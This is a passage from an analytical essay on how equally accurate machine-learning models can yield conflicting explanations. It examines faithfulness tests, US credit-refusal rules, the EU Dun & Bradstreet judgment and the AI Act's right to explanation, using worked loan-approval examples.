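The members of an ensemble may agree on the reason for a prediction. If a set of facts guarantees approval under every member, it also guarantees approval by majority vote, so the bank can report the shared reason without misdescribing any of them. But fewer facts may be enough to guarantee approval by the ensemble. Suppose there are three regions, and three models that all approve people with a job and savings and refuse people without a job. Among people with a job but no savings, one model refuses only those in the north, another only those in the south and the third only those in the west. Under each model, only a job and savings together guarantee approval in every region. Under a majority vote, a job alone guarantees approval, because at most one model refuses any given person with a job.

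If the bank makes its decisions with a tree distilled from the posterior, the path an applicant takes through the tree is a faithful explanation. If the bank still decides by the average and uses the tree only to explain, the tree must also agree with the average about unusual applicants. Suppose that, of 1,000 past applicants, one had only a job and one had only savings. A tree that splits on the job alone would match the average's decision for 999 of them. If a fifth of new applicants had only a job, the tree would match the average's decision for at most 80% of the new applicants. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, criticise existing surrogate methods for this kind of weakness and propose choosing the surrogate that imitates the model best in the worst case over a set of altered inputs.

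The argument against single explanations therefore fails as a general claim, though it does apply to a bank that averages the tied rules and then cites "her job" alone. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that researchers judge faithfulness by degree, and separately for different models and regions of input. This approach suits these cases better than a verdict on all Bayesian models.

### Faithful to the model, wrong about the world

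An explanation can be faithful to a decision but misleading about the world. For example, the bank that averages over its rules requires both a job and savings, even though "borrowers need both" is the rule it considers least probable.

*Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) distinguishes local, global and counterfactual explanations from accounts of how a model captures real patterns in the data. Hancox-Li argues that such accounts must be robust, meaning that several at least partly independent methods should produce the same explanation.

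The case for robustness depends on that independence. If two methods each have a 20% chance of misleading and their errors are independent, both will mislead only 4% of the time. If they share the same flawed data, both could mislead as much as 20% of the time. Models in a Rashomon set usually do share their data, and Hancox-Li leaves open how far they count as independent. Agreement between them is good evidence that an explanation does not depend on an arbitrary choice of model, but weaker evidence that it is true. For example, the image classifiers in an ensemble might all recognise horses by a photographer's watermark.

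Hancox-Li accepts that describing the one model in use is sometimes enough. A developer may only want to check that its calculations behave as expected, and experienced data scientists already know that other models could have performed equally well. Agreement between models matters more to a scientist looking for hypotheses or a developer deciding which data to collect next. It also matters when people will take the explanation as a justification. In Hancox-Li's view, giving them an explanation from one model without mentioning the many equally good alternatives would miseducate them.

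Hancox-Li gives the example of Dong and Rudin's study of the COMPAS data on reoffending. Among models of nearly equal accuracy, those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. A report that race hardly mattered could be accurate about one of these models but misleading about the data.

This freedom of choice also creates what Hancox-Li calls a moral hazard, because an organisation can pick whichever accurate model has the most presentable explanation. Hancox-Li cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people saw different explanations of the same black-box model for bail decisions. Participants found the model much more acceptable when the explanation left out factors they considered inappropriate, such as race and gender, although the explanations imitated the model about equally well. When an organisation chooses the model itself for its presentable explanation,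 tests of faithfulness offer little protection, because the explanation does describe the deployed model.

### Deletion and insertion tests

*RISE* (2018) proposed a method for explaining image classifiers and two widely used tests of explanations. The deletion test replaces an image's pixels, most important first, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. An explanation scores better if the probability drops quickly, which leaves a small area under the curve. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, and a fast rise scores better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

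The result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Suppose a model computes 3P + Q from two features, and a case has P = 1 and Q = 5. Replacing P with zero changes the output by 3, and replacing Q with zero changes it by 5, so Q seems more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by an average of 1.5 for P and 0.5 for Q, so P seems more important. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that different attribution methods are optimal for linear models under these two replacements. They also tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the deletion rankings changed considerably with the replacement. Insertion rankings were more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the network's training images.

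Even after the replacement is chosen, these tests are defined for only one explanation of one model. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight faithfulness tests in a common form. Each test takes one explanation and one model score, then compares that score between the original case and altered versions. To apply such a test to a posterior, a developer must first decide which model should supply the score.

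The table covers the case where "if A" and "if B" are tied. Each cell gives two falls in the approved applicant's predicted chance of repayment, in percentage points. The first is the fall if she loses the features named in the explanation, and the second is the fall if she keeps only those features. A perfect explanation scores 80 and 0.

| Explanation | if A | if B | if A and B | Average of the rules |
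|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her job | 80 / 0 | 0 / 80 | 80 / 80 | 42 / 42 |
| Her savings | 0 / 80 | 80 / 0 | 80 / 80 | 42 / 42 |
| Both | 80 / 0 | 80 / 0 | 80 / 0 | 80 / 0 |

The explanation "her job" gets perfect scores for one rule and the worst possible scores for another. Its scores for the average of the rules are middling because they combine these extremes, and they do not distinguish it from "her savings". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a check on whether an attribution's total matches the change in output, but this does not help either, because the attributions from all three rules pass it.

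"Both" gets perfect scores everywhere because neither test penalises unnecessary features, even though "if A" never uses savings. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) shows that such checks can be weak, since an explanation consisting of the entire input always passes a test of whether it preserves the prediction. If a classifier correctly labels a diagram of linked points as having no loops, a single point also passes, because one point has no loops.

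Some tests would rule out explanations that name only one of two tied features. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a reliability measure that requires an explanation not to systematically favour one of two perfectly redundant features. This requirement is sensible for an account of the data. But if every applicant with a job also had savings, it would count against "her job" as an explanation of the rule "if A", even though that explanation describes how the rule works.

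### Retraining tests

A prediction may collapse after pixels are deleted only because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to separate this effect from a real loss of information. ROAR deletes the pixels that an explanation marks as important from all the training and test images, then trains a new network on the altered training images. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the explanation identified pixels with useful information.

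Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut the original network's accuracy from about 77% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images still reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore happened because the images were unfamiliar to it.

Retraining creates a different problem, because the new network is not the one that made the prediction. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the test reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about a particular model. Suppose the bank uses "if A", deletes the job column from its records and trains a new model. The new model can use savings instead and be almost as accurate, so the job would appear unimportant even though the original rule used nothing else. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until the test has removed every redundant feature, and recommend measuring it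 at several levels of deletion to look for a sudden drop. Deletion curves without retraining are ambiguous in a similar way. *MCIR* (2026) observes that correlated features may compensate for deleted ones, but that the curves alone cannot show whether they did.

An attribution can also get a good retraining score without containing any information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) constructed an example in which processing an attribution erases everything it reveals about the model and still improves its score. They then blurred real attribution maps, which cannot add information about the network, and the scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. The test seems to favour compact patches. On a set of bird photographs, the retrained network's accuracy was 71% after half of each image's pixels were deleted at random, but 28% after one random rectangle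 of the same size was deleted.

### Metamorphic tests on a Rashomon set

Metamorphic testing is a software engineering method for cases where a tester doesn't know the correct output but does know how outputs should be related. For example, a program that calculates sines should give the same answer for 30° and 150°. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applies the idea to explanations by checking whether each model responds to changes in its features as its explanation implies.

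They trained 85 models from six families on each of two datasets, California house prices and wine quality. They kept every model whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine, all ensembles of decision trees. They then explained each model's predictions for 50 test cases with LIME and with SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method based on Shapley values. The table shows how often the results broke each expected relationship.

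| Expected relationship | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | – |
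| Changing a feature rated unimportant has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explanations usually distinguished the most important feature from the least important one and ranked features far better than random attributions did. The sizes of the attributions were much less reliable, especially for wine.

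The result most relevant to explanatory multiplicity concerns pairs of models with different top features. If the models really used different strategies, each should have been more sensitive to the feature it supposedly relied on. Pairs failed this check 66% to 76% of the time, which Spieker and colleagues describe as close to the result for random attributions. Both models in a pair have to pass, so 75% of pairs would fail if each model's result were an independent coin toss. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations often come from the explanation method and not from the models.

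This is a useful warning, but the evidence for it is limited. The models had different top features in only 3% to 12% of the comparisons behind these figures. The check also changes one feature at a time, so its result can differ from a correct Shapley value, as it did for the applicant's job under "if A or B". A failed check may therefore mean that the test and the explanation measure different things. Spieker and colleagues say that a violation calls for further analysis and does not by itself prove the explanation wrong.

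For wine, LIME gave all 27 models the same top feature in almost every case. Spieker and colleagues first take this to mean that the models reflect the features' true importance, but later warn that LIME may be hiding real differences. The warning seems wiser, because SHAP, applied to the same models, found different top features in 12% of comparisons. Before reporting a reason that all the models appear to share, a developer should check whether a second explanation method finds it too.

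## What to tell the person a prediction concerns

Suppose the bank averages its three original rules and refuses an applicant who has neither a steady job nor savings. "No job" and "no savings" are both true reasons, because the bank refuses everyone who lacks either a job or savings. If the bank's letter gives only the first reason, she may spend six months finding work, reapply and be refused again, because a job alone raises her predicted chance of repayment to 48%, and she needs 50%. If the letter gives only the second, she may save for a year and still be refused.

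Giving her both reasons doesn't tell her whether she needs to meet both conditions or only one. A second bank that uses the rule "if A or B" would also refuse her, and its letter could list the same two reasons, but there she could meet whichever condition is quicker. To make a plan, she needs to know that meeting either condition would have changed the outcome at the second bank, while the first bank required both.

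### Credit refusals in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must either give her the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she has a right to ask for them. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the lender can't just say that she failed its internal standards or scored too low.

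In its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short. A letter that lists only "employment, savings" therefore seems acceptable, although it doesn't tell her whether she needs one or both.

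The commentary also lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. It describes two methods for use with scoring systems and accepts any other that gives substantially similar results to either. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average of applicants at or just above the pass mark, and the other the average of all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons, as in these invented scores for a pass mark of 40.

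| | Points for job | Points for savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Average applicant at the pass mark | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Average of all applicants | 28 | 35 | 63 |

Compared with people at the pass mark, she is 15 points short on her job and 5 on savings, so her job is the main reason. Compared with everyone, she is 18 points short on her job and 25 on savings, so the main reason is her savings. With only two factors, the bank can report both, but a bank that scores dozens has to leave some out, and the method of comparison affects which reasons it reports.

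When the total is a simple sum, as here, each factor's shortfall equals the size of its Shapley value, averaged over baselines drawn from the comparison group. So the two official methods calculate attributions in the same way but use different baselines.

Regulation B therefore allows several reasons, and even several ways of choosing them, but it is written as if one identifiable system made the decision. A bank that picks one of many equally accurate models can take its reasons from that model and ignore the rest. A bank that averages its rules has to explain the average. Because the average depends equally on job and savings, giving only one of them is hard to reconcile with the ban on omitting a principal reason. The commentary has no provision for models that disagree. Its closest provision covers a single notice sent on behalf of several lenders. If the notice gives reasons, it must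 make clear which belong to which lender. A bank could label reasons by model in the same way, though models in an average don't make separate decisions.

The CFPB has withdrawn two circulars on these notices. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered refusals based on complex algorithms, and a 2023 circular covered the proper use of sample forms. Both lapsed on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 documents withdrawn together, and the NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, notes that the bureau did not question their content in the withdrawal notice. The duty itself comes from the Act and the regulation, which remain in force.

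The bureau also amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, which concern policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes. It does not list any change to the duty to give reasons.

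### The EU Court's Dun & Bradstreet judgment

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score. According to the Austrian court, that score suggested very good credit, although the actual profiling had led to her being treated as a bad risk. The explanation she received therefore apparently described a different calculation from the one used to assess her.

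In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people subject to fully automated decisions to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The main purpose is to let them express their view and contest the decision. Dun & Bradstreet must therefore explain how it reached the actual result.

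An expert in the Austrian case wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. So a provider cannot deal with multiple explanations by handing over the whole model, and it must still explain the prediction even when the calculation is complex.

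The Court suggested that, for profiling like this, it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This would help the refused applicant at the start of this section more than a list of factors. The averaging bank could tell her, "You would have needed both a job and savings," which describes its rule correctly and lets her know what to do.

The judgment assumes that the company actually applied one procedure, but not that the decision had only one reason. Many changes to a person's data might reverse a decision, and the Court did not say which of them a company has to mention. A bank that approves anyone with a job or enough savings could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a job would have been enough, without mentioning savings. She might then look for a job when saving would have been easier.

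Companies also cannot use trade secrets as a blanket reason to refuse an explanation. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and it can apply even when a person makes the final choice. Anyone who is significantly affected by such a decision and believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Those elements could include several reasons, though the article does not mention rival explanations for a single decision. A bank could reasonably treat disagreement among its models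 as part of the system's role, but the wording doesn't clearly require it to.

On paper, the right in Article 86 of the EU AI Act already applies. The Act's *Article 113* sets a general start date of 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules but did not change Article 86.

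Article 86 may have little practical effect yet, because the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include COBALT's example of creditworthiness assessment, those provisions start on 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether a system can count as high-risk under Article 86 before then. Under the Omnibus, the Act also applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before that date only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, this could keep a private bank's existing credit model outside Article 86 until the bank redesigns it. An applicant refused by a fully automated system in late 2026 has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

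### Trust and accuracy

It is much less clear how people respond to several explanations. In the user study of image explanations that Chockler and colleagues cite, seeing several explanations made people more confident in the classifier. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Model Multiplicity in Interactive Software Systems*, Luyten, Eerlings and colleagues propose showing people the output of several models, like a panel of expert advisers, partly because someone who sees only one model may trust it too much or too little. But they also warn that conflicting results could confuse people and erode trust, especially in medical diagnosis and judicial sentencing. Their position paper includes no experiment, so it provides no evidence about which effect is stronger.

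A change in trust would also be little evidence, by itself, of whether people make better decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct. When shown one explanation for each, the officer accepts them all and is right 80 times. When shown several, the officer accepts only 80. If 75 of those are correct, the officer has rejected 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations and is right 90 times. If only 65 are correct, the officer has rejected just five wrong recommendations along with 15 good ones, and is right 70 times. Trust falls by the same amount in both cases, but decisions improve in the first and get worse in the second. A useful study would therefore have to include cases where the model is wrong and record what people do with them.

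A loan applicant would benefit most from an explanation that helps her spot an error in her file or choose a workable plan. A loan officer has a different task, which is deciding whether to accept the model's recommendation, so findings about people who review predictions may not apply to the people the predictions concern.

### Choosing the convenient reason

A provider with several true explanations can give the one that suits it best. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, leaving race and gender out of the explanation made a model more acceptable. A provider can also choose between models, and the reversals that Brunet and colleagues found suggest that it can have many to choose from.

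A provider can easily avoid giving an explanation even when most models share it. Suppose an embarrassing factor is the top reason for a prediction in 90% of the provider's equally accurate models. If the provider trains 20 of them independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one has a different top reason. The provider can then deploy that model and explain its prediction faithfully.

One safeguard is to fix the selection rule before seeing anyone's result. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) proposes such a rule for predictions. It studies RisCanvi, a tool that prison staff in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess the risk of reoffending. From records of about 17,500 releases, Singh and Castillo built simple scoring models in which signs of rehabilitation can never raise a person's risk. Several of these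 models performed similarly well, and the rule gives each inmate the lowest risk that any of them assigns. Singh and Castillo report that the rule is effective against arbitrary differences between models.

The policy rates an inmate as high-risk only if every model does. It can therefore never raise more false alarms than any single model, but it may miss more people who go on to reoffend. External audits had already criticised RisCanvi itself for missing too many reoffenders.

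Singh and Castillo's policy concerns predictions, but a similar policy would also make conflicting advice harmless to a refused applicant. Suppose the bank approves anyone who satisfies at least one of its three rules. The applicant with neither feature could then get approved by finding a job, as in the advice from "if A", or by building up savings, as in the advice from "if B". However, the bank would also lend to people with only one of the features, who, by its average, are slightly more likely to default than to repay.

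A rule that selects only the explanation would take less work. The bank could commit to one baseline and one attribution method for all applicants, so it couldn't pick a convenient reason for each one. It would also have to commit in advance to a way of choosing the model, or it could still choose one whose explanations look good.

Another safeguard is to disclose the alternative explanations. Hancox-Li's worry about leaving people with an explanation from one model, when many others are equally good, supports this. But the letter must distinguish the deployed model's reasons, which describe the decision, from the rejected models' reasons, which show how easily the account could have been different. An applicant who confuses them may try to meet the criteria of a model that nobody uses. It may work better to give her a short explanation and give the full comparison to a regulator, much as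 the EU Court does with trade secrets.

Reporting only the reasons that all models share can leave nothing to report. For the applicant with neither feature, the only sufficient reason is "no job" under "if A" and "no savings" under "if B", so the bank would have to send an empty letter, which US law does not allow. The rule is also easy to abuse. In the example of the embarrassing factor, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 models has a different top reason, and that one model would be enough to keep the factor out of the report. A lower threshold, such as 80% of the models, would be harder to exploit, but someone would still have to decide which models count.

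### Babic's objection

Boris Babic of the University of Toronto doubts that after-the-fact explanations are worth giving. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* summarises his argument from a 2022 panel. A method such as LIME gives only one of several rationales that would fit a black box's prediction, and new data could change which one it gives. Babic compares this to a court clerk who explains a refusal of parole by saying that the prisoner wore an orange shirt. The rationale matches the data, but it doesn't help anyone understand the decision, let alone justify it.

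In his view, trust should come from testing and regulation. Patients take prescription drugs without knowing the biochemistry because they rely on the approval process. Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard University, the other panellist, agreed that people currently overvalue explanations of how a system works.

The objection is strong against a surrogate offered as a justification. But the orange shirt is a bad reason because the judge would have refused parole whatever the prisoner wore, and it would be a bad reason even if it were the only one offered. The averaging bank, by contrast, refuses everyone who has no job and everyone who has no savings, so each reason is true of the decision even though neither is unique. Nor does being unique make a reason good. If a bank refused people solely because of their postcode, the explanation would be unique and faithful, but the decision could still be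 unfair.

Testing also can't show an applicant whether the bank's prediction about her is wrong, even if it confirms that each of the bank's rules is wrong 10% of the time. A partial reason can sometimes reveal an error. If the letter mentions savings and she has plenty, she knows that the bank's record is wrong and can challenge it. But if the bank has also wrongly recorded that she has no job, a letter that mentions only savings won't reveal that mistake, and she may correct the first and still be refused. To catch both, she needs to see her data as well as the reasons, and the EU Court treats access to that data as a separate right.
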